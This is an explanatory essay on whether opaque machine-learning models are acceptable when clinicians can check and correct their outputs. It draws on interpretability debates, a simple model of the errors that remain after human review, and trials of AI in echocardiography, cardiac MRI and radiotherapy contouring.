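# When black-box AI models are acceptable because people can check and correct their outputs

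## The claim that checkable outputs excuse an opaque model

Machine-learning models get their rules from examples. To build one that finds tumours in scans, engineers collect scans with known answers, and a fitting procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match those answers. Models built this way can be very accurate, but many are black boxes, meaning people cannot follow how they get from input to output. Hospitals, courts and lenders use them anyway, and computer scientists, doctors and philosophers have argued for years about whether they should. One side holds that people should use models they can understand for serious decisions.

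In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue strongly for understandable models, but they allow that such a model is "probably not needed" where humans can verify or modify the decision afterwards. Their example is segmentation of the chambers of the heart, which means marking which parts of an image belong to each chamber. A cardiologist can see the line the model has drawn around a chamber and correct it where it is wrong, without needing to know why the model put it there.

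They also exempt low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement to show, and cases where the model is 100% reliable and its explanation would be trivial, such as finding that a mammogram contains no lesion. But they want a self-driving car to be interpretable even if it is very reliable.

The survey gives no argument for exempting models with checkable outputs, and read literally, the exemption covers too much. A judge can modify any bail decision that a risk score suggests, yet the survey treats one such score, COMPAS, as a leading example of the problems with black boxes. So the power to change an output is not enough. The person must also be able to recognize an error in time to correct it. The cardiologist can check the output against the image in front of her, but the judge would have to wait and see whether the defendant is arrested again.

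The car is a less clear counter-example than it looks. The obvious problem is that nobody can correct its vision system's output before a crash, but Rudin and colleagues object that no reason for the crash would be available afterward. Their objection applies to heart outlines too. If a cardiologist misses a bad outline and a patient is harmed, the hospital will want to know why the model drew it, and her general ability to check outlines won't explain that.

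### Black boxes, explanations and checks

A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to understand, like a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. It can also be one because its owner keeps it secret, even if its formula is quite simple.

An interpretable model is one that its builders constrain so that people can follow how it reaches its outputs. Rudin and colleagues write the task of building one as an optimisation problem:

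$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Loss}(f,z_i)\;+\;C\cdot\text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

Here $f$ is a candidate model, the $z_i$ are the $n$ training examples, and the loss measures how badly $f$ does on each. The penalty grows as the model gets harder to follow, and $C$ sets how much accuracy the builder would trade for simplicity. The builder can also impose hard limits, such as a maximum number of factors. What counts as easy to follow depends on the field. For a table of patient data it usually means few factors, but for photographs a model that used only a few pixels would not be useful.

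*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) reproduces a score for predicting seizures in intensive-care patients. A prior seizure adds one point, brief rhythmic discharges on the brain recording add two, and four other patterns add one each. A total of three points means a 50% risk. An algorithm chose the factors and the points, but a neurologist can add them up by hand and see what the score leaves out.

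A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes the usual approach as approximating the black box's reasoning from its record of inputs and outputs. For images, a common form is the saliency map, which highlights the regions that most influenced the output. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) uses "fidelity" to mean how accurately such an approximation imitates the black box. High fidelity means agreement with the black box, whether or not the black box is right.

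*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) presents transparency and post-hoc explanation as competing notions of interpretability. A person can check an outline against an image without either of them.

In an output check, a person or a program judges whether one particular output is correct, without looking inside the model. Validation measures how often a model is right over many cases that already have a ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the best available substitute for it. A hospital that validates an outlining model on 500 old scans might learn that it errs on 4% of them. That figure can help the hospital decide whether to buy the model, but staff can't use it to tell which of tomorrow's outlines are wrong.

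### What Rudin has against black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, directs much of her criticism at the popular compromise of keeping the black box and attaching a post-hoc explanation. Her main objection is that if the explanation matched the black box everywhere, one could discard the black box and use the explanation. So the two must differ somewhere, and the user cannot know where. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. Even an explanation that matches every output may not show how the model reached them, since two models can reach the same answers from different factors. Some explanations also carry very little information. Rudin shows saliency maps for a picture of a dog in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse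 flute".

Hatherley and colleagues accept that these explanations only approximate the model. They argue that an approximation can still help a doctor predict how the model will behave, and that human experts, too, often give reasons that do not match how they reached their judgements.

Rudin denies that opacity generally makes models more accurate, which makes the compromise harder to defend. She argues that simple and complex methods tend to perform about equally on properly prepared data with meaningful variables. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data led to significant improvements. She grants that deep learning has major advantages for images, but argues that builders can put some forms of interpretability into the network without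 losing accuracy. She had not yet found a high-stakes application that required a complete black box.

A decision-maker also often has information that the model lacks. With a black box, she cannot tell how far that information should shift the result, or whether the model has already counted it. Complicated models also need many inputs, which people can mistype. In the slides *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin calculates that a questionnaire with 137 hand-entered items has a 75% chance of containing at least one mistake if the error rate is 1% per item.

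She proposes a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

Much of this does not apply to the heart outline. The cardiologist compares the outline with the image, so there is no explanation to mislead her. She can use what she knows about the patient directly when she corrects the outline, and no one has to type in 137 items. The point about accuracy still applies. If an interpretable model drew equally good outlines, the fact that people can correct the opaque one would be no reason to prefer it.

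The exemption also conflicts with a claim elsewhere in the survey. Rudin and colleagues write that black boxes in medicine turn computer-aided decisions into automated ones, because physicians cannot understand the reasoning. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, object to this step, which they find in many arguments for explainability, because using an unexplainable tool is different from handing over the decision. They have the stronger argument, at least for heart chambers, since the cardiologist works with an opaque tool and still decides where the line goes.

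The meaning of "checking" also shifts. In her slides, Rudin says that anyone who uses a black box assumes the decision is low-stakes, since otherwise they would build a model whose calculations people can double- and triple-check. Under the 2021 exemption, checking the answer can replace checking the calculation. This concession is useful only to the extent that the checker has access to the right answer.

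### Accepting opacity because the model has proved accurate

Other writers tolerate black boxes for reasons unrelated to correcting individual outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, name ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that run without human intervention and need no explanation. They argue that explanation is unnecessary when a bad result has no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use thoroughly enough that they trust it despite its imperfections. Guidotti and colleagues likewise accept any black box for deciding whether a picture contains a cat, if nothing depends on the answer.

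Aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars both require a machine to act fast with lives at stake. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept collision avoidance systems on their record, while Rudin and colleagues would reject a black-box self-driving car whatever its record. Doshi-Velez and Kim's concept of incompleteness may reconcile these positions. They argue that interpretability is needed when people cannot fully write down what they want from the system. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and reason about. For a complex task, nobody can list all the scenarios in which the system might fail, and city driving seems much more open-ended than keeping two aircraft apart.

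Incompleteness is also a problem for people checking outputs, although Doshi-Velez and Kim do not put it that way. They describe a clinical system that its builders optimise for cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. A reviewer who looked only at the predicted cholesterol would approve recommendations that fail in practice. An output check also needs a standard of correctness that applies to the individual case. This makes discrimination in lending even harder to catch, because a single refusal can look reasonable when the pattern across thousands does not.

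The philosopher Alex John London is the best-known defender of opaque models in medicine, and Blackman and Veerapen treat him as the figurehead of that camp in their review of 34 publications. As they present his 2019 argument, knowledge of what causes disease is patchy, so medical decisions that nobody can fully explain are already common, and findings from rigorous testing are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. On this view, preferring less accurate models harms patients' health. Others in the camp point to acetaminophen and metformin, which doctors prescribe to great effect without a full account of how they work.

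The most serious reply in the review is that a validated model is less reliable in new settings than a validated drug. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training, but many of the images taken in poorly lit rooms at a hospital in Thailand were impossible to grade. Rudin describes a similar case in which a network had picked up on the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment, not anything about the patient's body. Blackman and Veerapen answer that openness about how developers built and tested a model would reveal such weaknesses, and that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data. They find no consensus in the literature and no trend towards one.

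The same division of labour appears in physics. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues that a generative model can stay opaque if it passes rigorous validation tests. For a trigger, the system that selects which events an experiment keeps, physicists don't need explanations of individual decisions, but they must understand the overall strategy well enough to spot selection biases. This makes sense because nobody can go back and inspect an event the trigger threw away. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) adds that an interpretable model as accurate as its black-box rival takes specialist work to set up, and that a biased inference in astronomy is unlikely to cause anyone serious harm. Rudin agrees that interpretable models take extra work, but replies that avoiding a flawed model is worth an analyst's time when the stakes are high.

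### How many errors survive review

Validation supplies the model's error rate. What review then does to those errors depends on three more quantities. Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $d$ the detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that the checker notices), $c$ the repair rate (the share of noticed errors that she puts right) and $f$ the chance that she spoils an output that was correct. The residual error, the share of outputs still wrong after review, is

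$$R = e(1-dc) + (1-e)f$$

The first term counts the errors that she misses or fails to fix, and the second counts the ones she introduces.

Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and a checker notices 80% of its errors, corrects 90% of the errors she notices, and spoils 1% of the correct outputs. In 1,000 outputs, she notices 80 of the 100 errors and corrects 72, leaving 28. She also spoils 9 of the 900 correct outputs, which brings the total to 37 errors. Her review therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 3.7%.

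Suppose the same checker reviews a better model, which errs 1% of the time. For every thousand outputs, she leaves 2.8 errors in place and adds 9.9 new ones, so the error rate rises to about 1.3%.

| Model's error rate | Errors left in | Errors introduced | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.95% | 2.35% |
| 2% | 0.56% | 0.98% | 1.54% |
| 1% | 0.28% | 0.99% | 1.27% |

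Review helps when $R < e$. Subtracting $e$ from both sides gives $-edc + (1-e)f < 0$, or

$$edc > (1-e)f$$

Checking helps only if the checker repairs more errors than she creates. With the numbers above, that requires a model error rate above about 1.4%. For a more careful checker, who spoils only one correct output in a thousand, the threshold falls to about 0.14%. So a very accurate model needs a checker who very rarely spoils correct outputs, and adding a human reviewer to every system for safety can make a good system slightly worse.

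The formula is crude. It treats outputs as either right or wrong, although a heart outline can be off slightly or by a centimetre, and it gives all errors equal weight. If the checker catches the trivial errors and misses the dangerous ones, $R$ will make her checking look better than it is. The formula also treats $d$ as fixed for each person, although the same reader may do well on clear images and badly on the unclear ones where the model is most likely to fail.

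Still, it makes the dispute about interpretability more precise. An interpretable model could help by lowering $e$, as Rudin reports from the electrical grid, or by raising $d$, if seeing the reasoning helps people notice that an answer is wrong. When the checker can already see the errors in the output, showing the reasoning can do little to raise $d$.

Automation bias and anchoring both worsen these quantities. Automation bias is following a machine's advice over one's own correct judgement or against contrary evidence. Hatherley and colleagues quote an older description by Kathleen Mosier and co-workers, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias mainly lowers $d$, since the checker accepts the line because the machine drew it. It can also raise $f$, when she changes something that was right because a tool flagged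 it as a mistake. Anchoring is the tendency to keep a corrected answer close to the original draft. An anchored cardiologist who sees that the outline is too small moves it outwards, but not far enough, which lowers $c$.

### What the check costs

Review also has to be worth the effort. If checking an output takes time $k$, the checker repairs a share $q$ of outputs, each repair takes $r$, and doing the task unaided takes $u$, then the model saves labour only when

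$$k + qr < u$$

Suppose, again only for illustration, that tracing a chamber by hand takes ten minutes, checking the model's outline takes two, and three outlines in ten need another five minutes of correction. Using the model then takes 3.5 minutes on average, which saves 6.5. But if the checker has to work out for herself where the outline should run, checking might take nine minutes, and the average would rise to 10.5, longer than tracing by hand. Some tasks inherently require this slower kind of checking. For example, verifying that a long summary of a patient's record omits nothing important requires reading the record.

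Building an interpretable model takes specialist work, mostly at the start, whereas checking outputs takes time on every case for as long as the model is in use. If an interpretable model made each check even slightly shorter than it would be with a black box, it could eventually save more time than it took to build in a busy clinic, but could never do so in a small one.

A department can always meet the condition on checking time by telling its staff to check faster, but they will then miss more errors. A report that a model cut the work from ten minutes to three is therefore of little use unless it also gives the share of errors staff catch in three minutes.

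## Tracing the heart's chambers on ultrasound

Rudin and colleagues gave heart outlines as an example but did not test how well cardiologists correct them. Two years later, a team from Stanford University and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles published a randomised trial in which cardiologists corrected outlines that a model had drawn on ultrasound images. Whether an error in an outline is serious depends on the number that doctors calculate from it.

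### From an outline to a number

An echocardiogram is an ultrasound recording of the beating heart. Doctors use it to measure what share of the blood in the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, leaves with each beat. This share is called the ejection fraction. A sonographer (the specialist who records the images) or a model finds the moments when the ventricle is fullest and emptiest, then traces the inner edge of its wall at each.

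The method of discs turns each flat tracing into a volume. Software draws a line of length $L$ from the valve to the tip of the ventricle, cuts the chamber across that line into $n$ slices of equal thickness, and treats each slice as a disc. Two views at roughly right angles give disc $i$ the diameters $a_i$ and $b_i$, so the volume is

$$V=\frac{\pi}{4}\cdot\frac{L}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i b_i$$

With only one view, the software assumes that the discs are circular and sets $b_i=a_i$. Then

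$$\text{ejection fraction}=\frac{V_{\text{full}}-V_{\text{emptied}}}{V_{\text{full}}}$$

Suppose a ventricle holds 150 ml when full. If 96 ml remain after the beat, the ejection fraction is 36%, and if 99 ml remain, it is 34%. Doctors use 35% as the threshold for considering an implanted defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart out of dangerous rhythms, so a difference of three millilitres can change a patient's treatment. A roughly ellipsoidal ventricle with 96 ml left in it is about 8.7 cm long and 4.6 cm wide. Moving the traced outline outwards by about a third of a millimetre on each side adds the three millilitres, and an error that small is very hard to see on an ultrasound image.

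Errors in the two tracings can also cancel. If both volumes are 5% too large, the ejection fraction stays the same. But if the volume of the full chamber is too small and that of the emptied chamber is too large, both errors lower the ejection fraction.

How the model traces the chamber is hidden, but anyone can redo the calculation from the tracing. A model that went straight from the video to "36%" might be just as accurate, but the cardiologist could check it only by making her own measurement.

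### The Cedars-Sinai trial

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) started with 3,769 echocardiograms from the summer of 2019. Twenty-five sonographers, with an average of 14 years of practice, traced all but 274, whose images were too poor. The researchers randomly assigned the other 3,495, so that the cardiologist received the model's tracing for 1,740 and a sonographer's for 1,755. The team had trained the model on 144,184 videos from Stanford and none from Cedars-Sinai.

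Ten cardiologists then opened the studies in their usual reporting software. They saw the whole recording, typically 60 to 120 videos, with one set of tracings on it, and could adjust the tracings to change the ejection fraction. Nobody told them whether the model or a sonographer had drawn the tracings. The model can trace every heartbeat, but the researchers showed its tracings for only one so that they would look like a sonographer's. Asked to guess the source, the cardiologists were right for 32% of studies, wrong for 24% and unsure about the remaining 43%.

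| Outcome | Model traced first | Sonographer traced first |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist changed the ejection fraction at all | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| Cardiologist changed it by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Average change from the draft | 2.79 points | 3.77 points |
| Average difference from an earlier cardiologist's reading | 6.29 points | 7.23 points |
| Change carried the patient across the 35% threshold | 1.3% | 3.1% |
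| Cardiologist's median time | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Sonographer's median time | 0 seconds | 119 seconds |

The researchers set out to show that the model was no worse than the sonographers, and it did better on their main measure, changes of more than five points. They added the 35% comparison afterwards. It counts only drafts that cardiologists moved across the 35% threshold, so it misses any that started on the wrong side and stayed there.

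Cardiologists reviewed the model's tracings only slightly faster than the sonographers'. Nearly all the labour saved was the sonographers' two minutes per study.

### Better drafts or weaker checking

Cardiologists will change fewer tracings if the tracings are better, but also if they notice a smaller share of the errors. Suppose 34% of the sonographers' tracings were off by more than five points, and the cardiologists noticed and changed 80% of those. That would give the 27.2% of tracings they actually changed. If they noticed the model's errors at the same rate, the 16.8% of its tracings they changed would imply an error rate of 21%. But the model's error rate could also have been 34%, the same as the sonographers', if the cardiologists noticed only about half of its errors.

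The cardiologists didn't know which tracings came from the model, so they couldn't defer to it more than they would to a person, which might have made them worse at detecting its errors. According to Stanford HAI's *Proving AI in the Clinic*, the researchers blinded the trial so that clinicians' attitudes towards AI would not affect the results. The model's errors could still be harder to see, for example if it draws a smooth, plausible line in slightly the wrong place. Cardiologists may also behave differently in a clinic, where they will usually know that software drew the line.

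The model's advantage came mostly from the ultrasound studies in which the cardiologists could not guess whether the model or a sonographer had made the draft. In those studies, they changed the model's drafts by 1.85 points on average and the sonographers' by 3.56. When they thought the draft was the model's, the difference was only 0.18 points, which could easily be due to chance. Perhaps a visible flaw leads cardiologists both to guess a draft's source and to correct it, but the trial was not designed to test this.

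The earlier readings help show whether the trial's cardiologists missed errors. In 2019 a cardiologist had interpreted each study for the patient's care, without the model's tracing. If the trial's cardiologists had been approving bad tracings from the model, their final answers should have been further from the 2019 readings than the final answers in the sonographer group were. They were about one point closer, so better drafts are the likelier explanation.

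However, a model can agree with earlier readers and still be wrong. If it has learned the average habits of many readers, it can agree with each of them better than they agree with one another, even where they share a bad habit. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* (2026), a review of AI in heart ultrasound, describes a validation on 602 studies in which a model differed less from any one human reader than three human readers differed among themselves.

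The ground truth is less reliable here than the example of a visible outline suggests. In both groups, about half of the final readings differed from the 2019 reading by more than five points. The cardiologist can see when a line cuts through the heart wall, but she can't reliably tell 34% from 36%.

He and colleagues also report anchoring. The final readings differed from the model's drafts by 2.79 points on average, but from the earlier cardiologist's 2019 readings by 6.29. If the cardiologists had judged each study afresh, they would probably have differed from the draft about as much as from a colleague. The gap was similar for the sonographers' drafts, at 3.77 points against 7.23. Part of the gap may arise because the draft and the correction usually concern the same heartbeat in the same video, while the earlier cardiologist may have measured a different one.

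Anchoring does little harm when the draft is good, and may even make readings more consistent. But the quality of the final answer then depends heavily on the draft. To measure how many errors cardiologists catch, researchers would have to put known errors in the drafts, as some have done in radiotherapy.

### Poor images

The trial took place at a single medical centre. The cardiologists never received the 274 studies (7% of the total) that could not be traced, which would probably have been the hardest to check. Another 648 studies had poor images that the sonographers could still trace, and the model had no advantage on these. The cardiologists changed the model's drafts by 4.22 points on average and the sonographers' by 4.27. On good images, they changed the model's drafts by 2.01 points and the sonographers' by 3.51. So the model helped most on images where the cardiologists could also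 see the edge of the chamber most easily.

A pilot study in South Korea offers weak evidence to the contrary. In *Fully automated artificial intelligence–based echocardiographic analysis substantially reduces workflow time*, Sun, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared an automated system with a reference that cardiologists had agreed on. Their sample included some poor images, and the system's ejection fractions passed the accuracy test they had set. But they studied only 40 examinations, and the paper lists a company among the authors' affiliations.

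Handheld scanners are a harder test for the software. In *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real-world patients* (2025), software produced an ejection fraction for 61% of handheld scans, while two human readers did so for 83% and 69%. On full-sized machines, the software and the human readers both averaged 77%. A missing number makes extra work for someone, but it is safer than a wrong one because it is easier to notice.

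### When the model drafts the whole report

In November 2026, researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, presented AI ECHO INSIGHT, a trial in which the model drafted a full preliminary report. David Ouyang, the last author of the Cedars-Sinai paper, was one of the trial's two principal investigators. *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that cardiologists substantially changed 50.6% of the model's drafts and 49.7% of drafts by sonographers and other cardiologists. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) reports that the cardiologists could not tell the two kinds of draft apart. The results come from a conference abstract that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

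The rates of change are much higher than at Cedars-Sinai, partly because a report contains many more items. A report counted as changed if any one of 15 items was changed substantially, and even a one-grade change in how badly a valve leaks was enough.

A more serious objection to the trial is that its accuracy rate would rise if cardiologists stopped paying attention. A copy of its registry entry on Syfrah (2025) defines that rate, the trial's main measure, as the share of studies in which the final report does not differ significantly from the draft. The researchers also planned comparisons with historical and consensus readings, and O'Sullivan writes that AI-assisted reports agreed more closely with the historical ones. O'Sullivan also quotes Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist outside the study, who asks how anyone knows that the historical reading was correct.

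Tadwalkar also thinks the headline time saving, from 8.5 minutes to 4.6, is misleading. The 8.5 minutes is an estimate of how long a cardiologist needs to write a report from scratch, but many cardiologists start from a sonographer's draft. Reviewing those drafts took 282 seconds on average, compared with 274 for the model's drafts.

Despite the similar overall rates, some differences matter to patients. The model's drafts did about as well as the sonographers' but not as well as the cardiologists'. The model was better at assessing the heart's pumping function and worse at estimating pressures on its right side and assessing aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Tadwalkar warns that understating stenosis in a report could delay a valve replacement.

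A severity grade is also harder to check than an outline, because the cardiologist has to assess the valve again. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), five cardiologists read echocardiograms with and without a model's advice. None accepted the advice consistently. Those who accepted more of it tended to improve more, so rejecting good advice can also reduce accuracy. Only two became significantly more accurate, and the average gain across all five could have been due to chance.

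### Heart MRI and the search for bad slices

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows the heart as a stack of slices, from the base near the valves down to the tip. Saad, Ammann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the robustness of an artificial intelligence segmentation model*, compared a model's outlines with experts' on 359 people, 255 of them patients with a range of heart diseases. They counted an outline as needing correction if it differed from the expert's by clearly more than experts usually differ from each other. On average, fewer than two slices per heart needed correction. Most discrepancies were in the slices near the base, where the anatomy is complicated and the contrast is often poor, and the right ventricle was harder to outline than the left.

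This estimates how much correction the outputs need, but nobody measured whether a busy reader would find those slices. The researchers had also excluded images with artefacts, all the scanners were made by Siemens, and several authors worked for the company.

The model overestimated left-ventricular ejection fraction by only 1.14 points on average, but its errors for individual patients could be much larger. The standard deviation was 4.86 points, so if the differences follow a bell curve, one patient in 20 falls outside a range from about 8 points too low to 11 too high. For patients with thickened heart walls, the standard deviation was 8.49. Saad and colleagues still advise manual review.

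*A semi-automated quality assurance tool for cardiovascular magnetic resonance imaging* (Hadler, Grassow and colleagues, 2025) presents Lazy Luna, a program for finding such failures. It takes two sets of outlines for the same hearts and plots how far the resulting measurements differ. The user can click on an outlying patient and see both outlines on each slice, with the areas of disagreement in different colours. The program also tests whether a model's average error stays within a tolerance range, which the researchers derive by having an expert trace at least 30 cases twice.

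They used it to compare a commercial model with an expert on 144 people. On average, the model made the full left ventricle slightly too small and the emptied one slightly too large. Each volume was within its tolerance, but the difference between them, which is the amount of blood pumped per beat, was 6.5 ml too low, against a tolerance of 4.5 ml. The model also often missed heart muscle in the basal slices and drew too much of it further down, so the total mass was within tolerance even though the outlines were wrong. A reviewer therefore has to check both the outlines and the final numbers.

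Hadler and colleagues also show that, in the basal slices, the expert and the model mostly disagreed about whether a slice contained heart muscle at all. The Dice coefficient for heart muscle (twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas) was only 20% across these slices, but 86% in the ones that both had outlined. A reviewer who is looking for crooked lines can easily miss this kind of mistake, because the slice may have no line on it.

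Lazy Luna needs an expert's outlines for comparison, so it suits validation and spot checks but not the routine review of new patients. Other methods estimate quality without a second reader. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the outline varies. Large variation can direct the reviewer to a doubtful slice, but the method won't detect a mistake that the network makes on every run.

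Hadler and colleagues add that a tolerance range does not reflect what an error means for a particular patient. A small error matters when the ejection fraction is near 35%, while a large one may not matter if the ejection fraction is far from any threshold. A hospital could therefore have a second person measure the borderline cases without seeing the first outline.

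## Outlining organs and tumours for radiotherapy

Radiotherapy departments also use AI to draw outlines that people then correct. These outlines determine which tissue gets a high dose of radiation, so missing tissue on one side of an organ and including extra tissue on the other are two separate errors. In heart imaging, such errors can cancel because doctors turn the outline into a number. Radiotherapy researchers have also given clinicians outlines with known errors and measured how much of the error the clinicians corrected, which the heart trial did not do.

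### From scan to treatment

Before treatment, the patient has a CT scan, which shows the body as a stack of slices. Staff outline, or "contour", the target they want to irradiate and the organs at risk they want to spare. The target often extends beyond the visible tumour because cancer cells may have spread into tissue that looks normal. Staff then widen the target by a margin, usually several millimetres, because patients and their organs move. Planning software searches for a set of beams that delivers the prescribed dose to the widened target and keeps each organ below its dose limit.

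An AI model draws the first contours, a member of staff reviews and edits them, and the rest of planning is unchanged. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) approved nine providers in 2023 on condition that a healthcare professional reviews the contours. Whoever approves a contour is responsible for its use.

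The software calculates the whole plan from the contours. If a contour leaves out part of the rectum, no limit applies to the dose there. If it includes tissue that isn't rectum, the plan may reduce the tumour's dose to spare that tissue. If the target's contour is too small, cancer cells outside it may survive. Patients usually receive the dose over many sessions (35 in one of the prostate studies below), and an error in the original plan affects every session.

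A large contouring error can be harmless where the dose is low, but an error of a few millimetres can matter where the dose falls steeply beside an organ. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore advises staff to check the target and the organs next to it first, and to edit a contour only if the change would affect the plan.

### The Dice score

Researchers usually compare a contour with an expert's by the Dice score, the measure of overlap that Hadler and colleagues used for heart muscle. For two contours that enclose the regions $A$ and $B$, it is

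$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

where the bars stand for volume. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose an organ has a volume of 100 cubic centimetres and the model's contour misses 5 of them but is otherwise correct. The overlap is 95, so the score is $190/195$, or 0.97.

Very different errors produce that score. If the organ is a sphere, the contour could miss 5 cubic centimetres by running half a millimetre inside the surface all the way round, which would hardly matter. It could also miss that volume by following the surface exactly except at one end, where it cuts off a cap 8 mm deep. If the tumour lies against that end, the plan will not protect the part of the organ that most needs protection.

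The same contouring error also lowers the Dice score more for small structures. A contour that is 1 mm too small all round scores 0.95 on a sphere of 100 cubic centimetres and 0.74 on a sphere of 1 cubic centimetre.

The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on either contour to the nearest point on the other. It is 0.5 mm for the thin rim and 8 mm for the missing cap, so it does distinguish them. Many researchers use the 95th percentile of these distances instead of the maximum, so that a few stray points don't determine the result. Neither measure accounts for the dose.

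### Routine use in England

NHS England, which runs the country's public health service, commissioned an evaluation of AI contouring in everyday work. For *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues (2026) collected records for 626 patients from eight departments. Six of the departments used AI, on 399 of the patients. The evaluation covered only the organs at risk.

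The first reviewers rated 396 sets of AI contours and judged that 15.9% needed no edits, 64.4% minor edits, 16.2% moderate edits and 3.5% major edits. No breast set needed more than minor edits, while prostate and head-and-neck sets needed the most editing.

Nobody compared these contours with an independent reference, so an unedited set may have been good or its reviewer may have missed errors. In some departments, a second person also reviewed the contours. These reviewers rated 184 sets and wanted edits to 42% of them, including moderate or major edits to 13%. The first reviewers may have missed errors, or the two may have disagreed about what was worth changing.

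AI also changed who checks the contours. Clinical oncologists, the doctors in charge of radiotherapy, took part in every review of manual contours but did only 38% of the first reviews of AI contours. Dosimetrists, who specialise in planning doses, did 43%, and therapeutic radiographers, who deliver the treatment, did 14%. This frees oncologists, who are in short supply in England, for other work. But the evaluation did not measure whether the other reviewers catch as many errors as oncologists do. The Royal College of Radiologists accepts delegation to trained staff, but warns that reviewing a contour is a different skill from drawing one and needs its own training.

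Patients with AI contours did not start treatment any sooner. Half or more of the AI contours were ready on the day of the scan, whereas manual ones took a median of four days. But departments book review sessions in advance, so the AI contours had to wait. Review finished a median of seven days after the scan in both groups, and treatment started after 17 days with AI and 15 without. Inverarity and colleagues found no significant difference after adjusting for differences between departments and patients. They measured time in days, so their data can't show how many minutes of work the software saved.

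### Clinicians' corrections of known errors

In *OSAIRIS*, Constantinou, Hoole, Wong and colleagues (2025) describe developing an open-source contouring model of the same name for the head and neck and the male pelvis. They put errors into the model's output and gave it to clinicians to edit. The clinicians removed 72% of the head-and-neck errors and 81% of the prostate errors. These figures count errors that clinicians both noticed and repaired, so they correspond to the product $dc$ in the formula for residual error. The researchers also found anchoring, which seemed stronger for some structures than for others.

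NHS reviewers marked 3.5% of sets for major edits. If they caught major errors at similar rates, between 4.3% and 4.9% of sets would have had one, and about one set in 100 would have passed the first review with a major error. This estimate is rough because the software and staff were different, and planted errors may be easier or harder to see than those a model makes.

Editing OSAIRIS contours instead of drawing from scratch saved 5.4 minutes (36%) per prostate patient and 30.3 minutes (67%) per head-and-neck patient. A head-and-neck case therefore took about 15 minutes instead of 45. The Hausdorff distance predicted editing time better than the Dice score did. In a blind comparison, clinicians did not rate their colleagues' best contours above the model's, so a reviewer has little reason to distrust a model's contour on sight.

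*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians' correction of contours under harder conditions at the University Hospital in Essen, Germany. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff scan the patient again at each session and adjust the plan to that day's anatomy. This matters in bladder cancer because the bladder fills and moves. Software carries the target's contour over from an earlier scan, and a physician corrects it while the patient waits.

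Thirteen physicians corrected draft contours in a simulation. They saw the first scan with its approved contour beside a later scan with a draft, and had to edit the draft to match the approved contour anatomically. They had up to 100 minutes for ten cases. Each physician saw every case three times within three months, each time with a draft from a different method, and did not know which method had produced it.

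All three methods reused the target contour from the first scan instead of drawing a new one. Two warped the first scan to fit the second, using AI contours of the bladder and rectum as a guide, and moved the target contour along with it. The third only aligned the scans and copied the contour across. The study therefore mainly tests how people correct a draft, and provides less evidence about AI models that draw contours directly.

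The researchers picked 13 patches of the target's surface where the two warping algorithms differed by more than 5 mm. To establish ground truth, they chose patches near a fixed landmark such as bone, lined up the two scans there and copied the original contour. In 151 of the 169 comparisons (13 physicians by 13 patches), the patch from the worse algorithm was still worse after correction.

That count does not measure how much error remained. According to the paper's abstract, physicians corrected 16% to 50% of the error on average, but the statistical model in the full text gives about 30%. On that estimate, a contour 10 mm out of place would still be 7 mm out after a physician adjusted it. Individual physicians corrected anywhere from essentially none of the error to 57% of it. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience did somewhat better than those with less.

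The physicians seem to have noticed many of the errors, since they adjusted the worse algorithm's patch more in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but they didn't move the line far enough. This looks more like anchoring than inattention, so telling people to be more vigilant may not fix it.

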